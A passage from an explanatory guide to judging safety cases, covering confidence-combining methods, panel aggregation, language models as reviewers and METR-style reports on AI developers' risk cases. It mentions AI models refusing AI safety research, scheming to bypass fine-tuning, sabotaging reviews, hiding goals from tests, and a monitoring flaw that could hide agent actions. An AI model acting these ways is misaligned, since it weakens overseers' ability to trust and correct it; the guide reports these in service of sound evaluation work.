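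The other rules give different answers from the same ratings. If S1, S2 and S3 are complementary, belief in T is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which corresponds to "high confidence". The panel could also treat the assistant (S1 and S2) and the nurse's check (S3) as alternative arguments, each with its own step rated 0.8. The two arguments then give beliefs in T of 0.51 and 0.64, which combine to 0.82, or "very high confidence".

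The panel can use the alternative rule only if the two arguments are independent. A nurse does see every unflagged patient within ten minutes, but the night nurse objected that nurses read the assistant's verdict first. The rule therefore applies only if hiding the verdict has made the two checks independent. The choice of rule matters more here than an evaluator's exact rating. Even if S1 fell a whole step to "high confidence", the necessary rule would still give "low confidence" for T.

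In Cyra and Górski's method, the person who writes the argument chooses the rule for each step and the weights for complementary premises. That suits a developer checking its own work, but in an outside review it would let the company choose how generously to combine the panel's answers. The evaluators should choose the rules and weights before they see any results.

### How much precision the answers can bear

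Cyra and Górski ran an experiment to assign numbers to the phrases in their rating scale, because the levels might not be evenly spaced. The 31 participants were final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on such arguments. Each student worked with one rule (necessary, complementary or alternative) and five short arguments. They judged each argument's conclusion ten times, each time given a different set of ratings for the premises or the competing arguments. They then repeated ten of these 50 judgements.

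The researchers used 24 questionnaires. They dropped the others because answers were missing, a student had cheated on the repeated questions, or the answers were clearly unreasonable, such as great confidence in a conclusion whose premises were almost certainly false.

When students judged the same conclusion again from the same ratings, their confidence typically differed from their first answer by 0.84 to 1.03 steps, depending on the rule. (These are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large ones.) Their decisions differed by 0.62 to 0.87 steps. The fitted formulas differed from the students' confidence by about as much, 0.90 to 1.10 steps. Cyra and Górski reasonably say that no formula could have done better with these data.

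If one person's answer moves by a step when nothing has changed, a calculated "low confidence" is hard to tell from "very low" or "high". Errors in the inputs make this worse. If all four ratings in the triage case were one step lower, belief in T would be 0.6⁴, or 0.13, and if all were one step higher, it would be 1. Four errors will seldom all point the same way, but reporting confidence in T as 0.41 still overstates how precise the ratings are. One digit is enough, and the panel should state the range it gets by moving the most important ratings up and down a step.

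The experiment also measured how well the formulas match people's opinions, which could themselves be wrong. Experienced assessors might give steadier judgements than students, or they might just follow their own habits more consistently.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report with a journal version in 2017. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's worked example, then changed the example slightly and looked for results that no sensible assessor would accept.

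They found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example was unsuitable, so the lack of counterexamples does not show that these three are sound.

Some counterexamples showed that a method could hide missing evidence or evidence against a claim, and it is easy to build one for the complementary rule. Suppose the company divides T into ten equally weighted hazards, and the panel rates nine "for sure acceptable" and the tenth "for sure rejectable" because nobody watches patients in the corridor. If the argument step is certain, belief in T is 0.9 and disbelief is 0.1. The nearest phrase is "for sure acceptable", although everyone agrees that patients in the corridor are in danger.

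Other counterexamples depended on how an author divides up the hazards, which is often arbitrary. If the company split its nine controlled hazards into nineteen smaller ones of equal weight, the corridor's share would fall from a tenth to a twentieth, even though the department would be no safer.

A careful panel would use the necessary rule for hazards and avoid both results, but the method would then be only as good as the panel's understanding of the argument.

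Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence for the proposals and found little. Most papers offered one plausible example. Cyra and Górski's experiment was one of the few attempts to test a proposal. Graydon and Holloway call its results encouraging, but object that the researchers used the same data to fit the formulas and to test them, and that a few students judging five arguments may not represent assessors in general. For another method, researchers had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the experts had no data on its accuracy either.

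Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Counterexamples alone can't show that the methods do worse than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed method could still be better on average, but they want controlled experiments or historical studies to show it. It is fair to expect this evidence from those who recommend the methods, because a calculated figure looks more authoritative than an opinion.

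### Soundness first, numbers afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the twelve methods failed because they were doing "double duty". Each used one calculation to decide both how confident to be and, implicitly, whether the argument was any good. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first decide whether every step is valid and every premise has enough support, and they look for defeaters. They calculate confidence only if the case passes these checks.

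The order of work disposes of the corridor example. The tenth hazard fails, so T is unsupported and nobody gets as far as averaging.

Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby write that the absolute values "carry little significance". They use the calculations to compare arguments, find the weak parts of a case, and decide where spending less on evidence would do the least harm. In 2022 they expected the final decision to be an overall human judgement that takes many factors into account.

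They have since changed the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, though they keep them for some kinds of step. Their objection is that the rules produce very low numbers and mostly ignore the argument's structure. The new method asks why a step has several subclaims:

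- **Diverse** subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90%. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.
- **Partitioned** subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, so the assessor takes an average weighted by risk. If three sets of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
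- **Contained** subclaims overlap completely, so the assessor takes the highest confidence and ignores the rest.

The assessor then multiplies the result by her confidence that the subclaims really are diverse, or really do cover everything.

This makes much more sense than using one rule for every step, and a second good piece of evidence can now raise confidence. But the last multiplication can still produce odd results. If the assessor is only 90% sure that testing and static analysis are independent, it lowers the 99.5% to about 89.5%. That is below the 95% she had from testing alone, though favourable evidence shouldn't reduce her confidence. The sensible response is to try the other rules too, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for subclaims that may be correlated. The independence assumption matters most when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, but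 without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't work against the new method. The order of work is a large part of the reason, because the partitioned rule alone would still give the company 90% even with nobody watching patients in the corridor. A method that handles the known counterexamples can still give the wrong numbers.

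### Words instead of numbers

A panel could also avoid numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give one example against doing this and one in favour. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

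The doctoral thesis *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) offers a compromise called Certus. Evaluators state their belief in phrases such as "very high belief", and a small programming language describes how belief passes from one claim to the next. Certus represents each phrase as a fuzzy set, to which a value can belong partly. It also takes account of defeaters, and it can make belief depend on whether a document has arrived or on a measurement from the running system. The hospital could use such a measurement to lower belief in S3 automatically in any month when too many checks were late.

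Diemert designed Certus around what the practitioners he had interviewed wanted. He evaluated it by analysing how stable its results are, how sensitive they are to changes in the inputs, whether it can express different kinds of reasoning and whether it works for large arguments. He also did a case study. These are the right things to check first, but they do not show whether a panel using Certus reaches better verdicts. Using words instead of numbers avoids false precision, but someone still has to make the hardest judgement, which is choosing a rule for every step.

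### Whose answers to combine first

All these methods start with one rating for each part, but the hospital has nine evaluators. It can pool their ratings for each part and then calculate T, or calculate T from each evaluator's answers and then pool the results, and these two approaches can give different values of T.

Suppose T depends on only two independent claims, and two evaluators rate them like this:

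| | S1 | S3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Night nurse | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

If the facilitator averages the ratings first, confidence in T is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is higher than either evaluator's own figure. Suppose instead that the doctor gives both claims 0.9 and the nurse gives both 0.3. The averages are still 0.6, so averaging first still gives 0.36, but the doctor's own figure is now 0.81 and the nurse's is 0.09, which average 0.45. Averaging first gives too high a figure when evaluators doubt different claims, and too low a figure when the same evaluator doubts them all. For two claims, the difference between averaging first and averaging the evaluators' own figures equals the covariance between the two columns of ratings.

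With pass or fail votes, the effect can reverse the verdict. Suppose one evaluator rejects only S1, another only S2 and the third only S3. Every item passes by two votes to one, so the panel approves T, even though all three evaluators think the case fails. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and no voting rule eliminates it entirely.

Calculating T separately for each evaluator preserves the way her judgements fit together, but it requires her answer on every item, and the night nurse can't properly judge the test statistics. When a panel has mixed expertise, the facilitator should therefore pool judgements item by item, counting only evaluators competent to judge that item, after the panel has dealt with each specific objection. In the three-evaluator example, approving T is much less strange if the reasons for all three rejections turn out to be weak.

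The facilitator can still do the separate calculation for anyone who answered every item, and compare the result with the confidence in T that person stated directly at the end of the questionnaire. Suppose the nurse who assesses hospital software had stayed on the panel, her ratings gave 0.4, and she said she was 90% sure of T. She may know something that isn't in the case, or the facilitator may have combined her ratings using a different rule from the one she had in mind. Or she may not have noticed how much her small doubts add up to, in which case she might want to lower her 90%. The facilitator could find out which in a five-minute conversation with her.

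## Language models as additional evaluators

The hospital pays for more than sixty days of work on the triage review, so someone on its board will probably suggest giving part of it to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tried models in three of the panel's jobs: proposing defeaters, checking a case against review rules, and standing in for the experts in a Delphi. Early results, from models released in 2025 or before, support using them for the first job, part of the second and very little of the third.

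### Proposing objections, and grading them

The two reviewers who scored GPT-4's defeaters for the cruise control and CERN cases often disagreed about which ones were good, but both thought that most were. By Rohlinger and colleagues' counts, each reviewer gave the top mark to between 67% and 73% of the reasons. One CERN defeater was that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses. A weaker one, about cruise control, was that nobody had analysed the inside of the radar and machine learning system, but it didn't identify the claim this affected.

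A high mark doesn't make an objection true. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Graydon, which found that such work tends to redefine defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in reasoning. A model might list twenty ways a triage patient could be harmed without including the objection that T doesn't follow from S1, S2 and S3, so the facilitator should ask for both hazards and flaws in reasoning.

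A model can write a hundred objections in a few minutes, but somebody then has to sort them. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the sorting too. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater into 768 numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers to predict the reviewers' marks. Some versions also used how closely a defeater's wording resembled the part of the case it attacked. They trained the classifiers mostly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, but the reviewers had disagreed on most of the 92 test examples.

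The main result was an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and misses lower the score. However, a mark appears to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer's. Neither reviewer gave a 0 to any flaw or reason in the test examples, so whenever one gave a 1 and the other a 2, both marks counted as correct. The published counts imply that a rule giving every reason a 2 would have matched at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters. The classifier nearly followed that rule, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42.

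The classifier's agreement with individual reviewers on the flaw and the reason ranged from a kappa of −0.09 to 0.34. Rohlinger and colleagues note that this is higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, but they had picked the test examples largely because the reviewers disagreed. A facilitator who used this classifier to discard weak objections would keep nearly all of them.

### Checking a case against review rules

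Yu and colleagues had models review whole cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. They turned Kelly's four review stages into rules that told the model to name the box with a problem, describe the problem and suggest a repair. They tried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases, including those for a pain-relief pump and part of Baidu's self-driving software. None of the four cases had more than 76 boxes, whereas CERN's had 506.

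Each model reviewed each case at each stage five times, with three kinds of instructions: a bare request, a request with the rules, and the rules plus a worked example. This produced 960 reviews, which one of the researchers scored from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best. Reviews from bare requests averaged 2.9 to 3.6, depending on the model, and those with rules averaged about 2.0 to 2.6.

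The averages hide a large difference between stages. These are the scores for usefulness alone, with the rules but no worked example:

| Model | Well-formedness | Criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.20 | 3.55 |

A panel most needs criticism of the argument, but the models were more useful for finding formal errors. One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters for the Baidu case was that if the testing logs didn't cover both design and operation, they might not support the two claims that relied on them. That is a fair question, but anyone could ask whether a piece of evidence is complete without having read it.

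Even the formal checks were unreliable. In one review, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in the pump case. Because of the same duplicates, Gemini wrongly reported that a claim about patients receiving too little of the drug had no support. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims. They also flagged supporting documents as problems because nobody had given them the documents.

The models also rated the cases. Their average ratings looked similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with kappas from −0.16 to 0.15. A panel should therefore ignore a model's overall mark for a case. Yu and colleagues had no list of the true flaws in each case, so their study could not measure what share of flaws the models would find.

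### A Delphi with fifty copies of one model

Calculating confidence in a top claim requires probabilities for the parts at the bottom. In the 2025 study that arrived at 99.3% for each part of a small argument, Barrett and colleagues also tried to get such probabilities from a Delphi without people. It worked like this:

1. They set up 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst.
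2. Each copy received a description of an event and gave a probability that it would happen by a set date.
3. A program calculated the mean and standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, it treated this as consensus and stopped.
4. Otherwise, each copy received a summary of the answers and gave a new probability, for up to five rounds.
5. The program took a weighted average, giving more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

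The variety on this panel came partly from the roles and partly from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Barrett and colleagues set it to 1.5 because the answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2.

The weighting in the last step favours evaluators who stubbornly keep their ratings. On the triage panel, the statistician's rating would count for less because she changed it after hearing about the nurses' log.

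To validate the method, Barrett and colleagues used 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The copies were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had six more months of news. The copies also tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong (p = 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for significance).

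This is a decent result for a small model, but good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "35%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. The copies did give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight defeaters for an argument that an AI system could not add to the risk of cyberattacks. Seven got probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), got 19%. Over ten repeats, each figure typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

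Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong. One defeater, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", got 71%. As worded, it has no date and no test for whether it has come true, so nobody could check whether 71% was a good answer. The Metaculus questions had both, so success on them is little evidence that the method works on the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues present the method as worth investigating further, and think a mix of people and models would do better. A panel that wanted to try it with a current model would have to repeat the validation, using questions much closer to its own case.

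### Judging work that has no answer key

In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested a harder kind of judgement by measuring how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

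The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Other researchers who had not taken part in the same discussions would have matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so most of the differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, and every other model they tested scored within that range.

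Some of the errors matter for anyone planning to use a model as an evaluator. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A model reviewing a safety case could similarly give the company too much credit for addressing each heading in the hospital's brief.

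The human figure of 77% also needs careful interpretation, because it applies to comparisons that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear. The labels also came from people who had talked to a colleague, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, and with low-confidence judgments included, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is about chance.

TASTE is poor evidence about whether a model can find a gap in W. The researchers were weighing importance, novelty and feasibility, and nobody can look up the right answer. But once somebody points out a gap, such as nurses seeing the assistant's verdict first, anyone can check it. Models seem to do much better where results can be checked. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems on which experiments produced a measurable score. The best model, Opus 5.5,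 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half as much computing.

TASTE is more relevant to the panel's overall verdict. The panel must judge whether the case is good enough for the hospital to switch the assistant on, and it has no score to check that judgement against. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like this, because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass undetected. The same reasoning supports using models to raise objections, which people can check, and keeping them out of the verdict.

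### Copies, relatives and the developer's own model

Fifty copies of a model have the same training, so they will tend to share its blind spots. Raising the temperature adds random errors, which averaging removes, but the shared errors remain. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, all fifty would be worth about 1.2 independent judges under the formula for averaging several judges, though nobody knows the real correlation. Telling one copy to act as an economist doesn't give it knowledge that the others lack. The facilitator should count all the copies of a model as one source.

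Models from different companies are a better choice, though they were probably trained on much of the same text. The near-zero agreement that Yu and colleagues found is not enough to show independence, because ratings that are mostly noise would also disagree. Independence is useful when one model finds flaws that another misses.

A developer's own model has a conflict of interest because the developer trained it, can retrain it and profits if the case passes. The hospital should not rely on any model that the company built or that runs inside the assistant. The conflict is worse when the case is about the model itself. If Anthropic argued that Claude would not sabotage its work, a favourable review by Claude would be worthless, because a model that did sabotage work might also sabotage the review. Specific objections from Claude would still be worth reading, since people could check them.

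If the company knows which model the panel will use, it can keep rewording the case until that model's output contains no objections, even if it has no connection to the model. The hospital should not reveal its choice until the company has submitted the final version.

### A use the hospital could defend

The hospital can use models to lengthen the list of objections and leave every decision to the evaluators:

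1. The evaluators write down their own doubts before anyone shows them a model's.
2. The facilitator gives the case and its supporting documents to two or three models from different companies, under terms that protect confidential material. For each step, she asks what is wrong, where and why, with a page number. She asks separately what is missing.
3. Two people merge duplicates and remove objections that cite a box or page that doesn't exist. They don't remove an objection for seeming weak.
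4. The facilitator mixes the remaining objections with the evaluators' own, without saying who or what produced each one. Competent evaluators then answer or accept them in writing.
5. The report names the models and gives the number of objections from each that the panel accepted.

The models do not rate or vote. A lack of objections from them is not evidence for W. Yu and colleagues mention over-reliance on models as a known risk, and a tired panel will be very tempted to take an empty list of objections from a fluent program as support for W.

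If the models add 60 objections and two evaluators each spend ten minutes on every objection, this adds 20 hours of work, or two and a half paid days. The hospital can set a limit in advance and start with the objections to W and S3. It can also save some time by having a model look for duplicate labels and unsupported claims before the panel starts, as long as the facilitator checks the results.

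A language model can't base an objection on anything outside the documents. Its output might well include a question about whether the hourly log is accurate, but only the night nurse knows the answer.

### What would justify a larger role

The hospital can also give models the planted-flaw test, using the same practice case as for the evaluators. The case must be unpublished, because a published one may be in a model's training data. The most useful figure is the number of flaws that a model found and every evaluator missed, since a model adds nothing if it finds only flaws that the evaluators also found.

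The same test can measure whether two models miss flaws independently. If each model misses 40% of the flaws and their misses are independent, both would miss only about 16%. If they miss the same 38%, the second model is hardly worth running. A dozen flaws are too few to measure this, so a regulator or research group would have to pool results from many practice cases.

A model would also need to do well on seed questions about the panel's subject, and give nearly the same answers when the facilitator reorders or rewords the items, before anyone used its ratings or probabilities. TASTE suggests that current models would struggle to give consistent answers when the items are reordered.

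The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment with human panels. Researchers could give some panels a model's objections and others the same amount of extra time to think, then compare how many planted flaws each group found and how many false objections it accepted. If the panels with a model did clearly better on new cases, that would be a good argument for using models routinely in reviews. Researchers would still have to repeat the tests for each new model, because a result for one model may not hold for the next.

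## Reporting the verdict and following it up

The medical director will decide about the triage assistant after reading the panel's report. Other people, such as a second hospital that wants to buy the assistant or a lawyer looking into an accident, may read it later without meeting an evaluator. They need to know what the panel judged, what it saw and how far to trust its verdict.

### What to put in the report

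The hospital's report should contain:

- the question, word for word as the hospital set it;
- the version the panel judged, say version 4 of the case, dated 14 January, for release 2.1 of the assistant;
- the nine evaluators, their ties and recusals, and which items each of them judged;
- the documents they read, the ones they asked for and didn't get, and the facts they took on trust;
- a finding for every claim and argument step, with page numbers;
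- the disagreements, with the best reasons on each side;
- the verdict;
- the conditions under which the verdict lapses.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best published examples to follow. Each starts with a synopsis of Anthropic's argument, which is worth copying because it lets the developer correct any misreading while the review is still a draft. METR then lists the public and non-public evidence, rates the main claims, explains its disagreements one by one and recommends further tests. It also says what it could not judge. In May 2026, for example, it did not look deeply into whether AI would automate AI research before other dangerous research, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

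The evaluators' ties are still the weak part, though other sources supply some of the missing facts. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

### Rating each claim

METR rates each main claim on three things. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information is whether the developer has explained the evidence clearly, or has left gaps that it could easily fill. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, on the developer's evidence or any other. In the updated May 2026 review, the ratings were:

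| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key domains | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issue(s) | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
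| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the first claim, its risk reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

The second row is an argument step. METR gave it its own row so readers can distinguish doubt about the inference from doubt about what the model can do. A triage report should also give W its own row.

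A table like this can also show when one weakness affects several claims. In March 2026, METR found significant issues with Anthropic's case on three of the eight routes by which a model might sabotage something, all because Anthropic relied on the same alignment assessment (its tests for harmful goals). METR suspected that the model could tell when it was being tested. It was also uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide such goals from the assessment, yet it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone how METR could reasonably doubt that claim and still accept the conclusion, so a panel should add a column stating what happens to the top claim if the claim in that row is false.

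Behind the ratings is a list of individual issues, each with a severity:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue probably does affect the key conclusion.

"Sufficient" in the table means METR found nothing worse than a minor issue. "Significant issue(s)" is a better label for the middle rating than the one used in 2025, "non-critical", which sounds like good news.

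### Two verdicts, not one

METR agreed in May that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original risk report. It agreed because of its own tests and the model's months in public use.

That evidence mostly did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether a model is safe to release, so the case has to be good enough without that evidence. The next model will also be more capable, and its developer may well reuse the argument. If METR had published only "we agree", readers would have given the argument credit for things METR knew from other sources.

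The same thing can happen on a small panel. The evaluators may believe T because the night nurse told them that somebody walks through the waiting room every few minutes. A second hospital could copy the case, with the panel's approval attached, and put the assistant in a department where nobody walks through. If the panel's belief depends on a fact like this, the company should add the fact to the case as a claim, with evidence, so that the panel can judge it like any other claim.

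The opposite combination, where evaluators judge that the case establishes T but think T is probably false, should not arise. If they think T is probably false, they must have a reason, and that reason is a defeater that somebody has to answer before the case establishes T.

METR's severity levels do not separate its verdict on the conclusion from its verdict on the case. They measure how much an issue affects METR's agreement with the conclusion, and METR can agree for reasons the case does not give. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue, even though METR found the evidence inadequate in one of them. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had fallen short. A panel should therefore call a finding critical if the case does not establish its top claim until someone resolves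 that finding.

### Four tests for redactions

Developers remove confidential passages before they publish a case. A reviewer who has read the full text can tell everybody else whether the missing parts matter. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to ask all reviewers who see the redacted text whether the redactions are appropriate. METR applies four tests:

- Scope: what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much? In 2025 Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete.
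- Justification: are the stated reasons the real ones? In March 2026 Anthropic had removed one passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security.
- Balance: does the developer's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? METR thought so for all five redactions in that report, though Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost.
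- Materiality: do the missing passages bear on anything the reviewers and the developer disagree about? In 2025 some did, because they concerned how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. METR asked for a summary, and Anthropic added some details to the public version.

A developer can pass all four tests by leaving sensitive material out of the case entirely. The automated-research argument contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A panel should add a test of its own and list the unpublished evidence that the case depends on.

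The panel's own report may need redactions too. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions to a METR report in November 2026 limited how precisely METR could describe the pace of the company's progress. For its assessment of four companies earlier that year, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any panel can include a similar statement if its contract lets it do so honestly.

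### What the developer may change

The company should see the draft, because it may catch mistakes that the panel would miss, such as a figure read from the wrong column of a test report. The company should have a fixed time to comment, perhaps two weeks, and the panel should publish any comments it rejects, with its reasons. The company may correct facts and ask for narrow redactions, but it may not alter a finding.

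AI developers were still arguing about these terms in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to comment on reports and approve them. This right of approval gives Anthropic a veto, like the one METR accepted while piloting its reviews, and new firms are the least able to refuse it.

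OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, are better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The hospital could use this rule for the rota manager's remarks, because it protects him from misquotation without letting his employer suppress an awkward fact.

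### A log of findings

Every finding needs somebody to deal with it and somebody else to check that they have. The triage panel's log might look like this:

| Finding | Severity | Owner | What would close it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses see the assistant's verdict before they see the patient (W) | Critical | The company's head of software | Release 2.2 hides the verdict, and an evaluator tries it on the ward | Open |
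| The test cases don't resemble night-time patients (S2) | Critical | The company's head of testing | New test cases, or a claim about daytime only | Closed: T now covers daytime only |
| Nurses fill in the log of their checks at the end of the shift (S3) | Significant | The hospital's rota manager | A time stamp on each check, and two weeks of records | Closed: an evaluator read the records |
| "Unattended" has two meanings | Minor | The company's case author | One definition, used throughout | Closed |

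The hospital, which commissioned the review, is responsible for resolving the third finding. It may be less keen to follow up its own findings than the company's, so the facilitator should keep the log.

Reviewers should not close a finding just because the system's owner says it is fixed. In July and August 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary, so nobody else could check the fixes either.

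METR marks some findings "resolved by private correspondence", and the hospital should copy this label. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the issue. Readers can tell from the label that the reviewers are satisfied but that the published case still lacks the explanation.

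METR also notes when a private answer made an issue less severe but didn't resolve it. For example, it had a significant issue with how Anthropic checked whether its training environments rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results and said that the automatic scan had failed for 4% of the environments, but people had done a basic review of those. METR kept the issue in its review as a minor one.

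If the company revises its case during the review, the panel should publish two versions of its report, one on the original case and one on the revised case. Publishing only the second would make the original case look better than it was. The issues in METR's first pilot review fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. METR gave the earlier totals only in a footnote, but its 2026 reviews list the issues it removed. In May, METR removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. A panel should leave such findings open until it has seen the new wording.

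### From findings to a yes or no

The hospital also has to decide in advance how nine people's opinions become one verdict. Suppose the case has a fatal flaw that each evaluator has a one-in-four chance of noticing. Suppose also that each evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a good case, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they vote without talking. Then the rules compare like this:

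| Rule for approval | Chance of approving the flawed case | Chance of rejecting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| A majority approves | 95% | Under 1% |
| Everybody approves | 8% | 61% |
| No critical finding is open | 17% | 9% |

A majority vote is dangerous because the panel rejects a flawed case only if most evaluators notice the flaw. If acceptance must be unanimous, one evaluator who notices the flaw can block it, but so can one who is mistaken. Unanimity also puts the last holdout under great pressure to give in.

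The figures for the last rule assume that evaluators put their objections in writing and that, after replies are exchanged, nine in ten correct objections are upheld and nine in ten mistaken ones are dismissed. If only half of the correct objections were upheld, the rule would approve the flawed case more than half the time, so the quality of the replies matters more than the number of votes.

The hospital should probably approve only if every item passes and no critical finding is open. People who want approval will then argue over which findings are "critical", since a finding downgraded to "significant" no longer blocks it. When evaluators who are competent to judge an item disagree about severity, the higher rating should stand until somebody answers the finding. Under METR's definition of "critical", the approval rule would not have blocked the automated-research argument, which is another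 reason to define the word in terms of the assurance case.

A "yes, if" verdict is risky because people remember the "yes" and can forget the condition. If the panel would approve daytime use once release 2.2 hides the assistant's verdict from nurses, the report should read "no, until the panel has checked release 2.2", so that the assistant stays off if everyone forgets the condition.

### Minority reports

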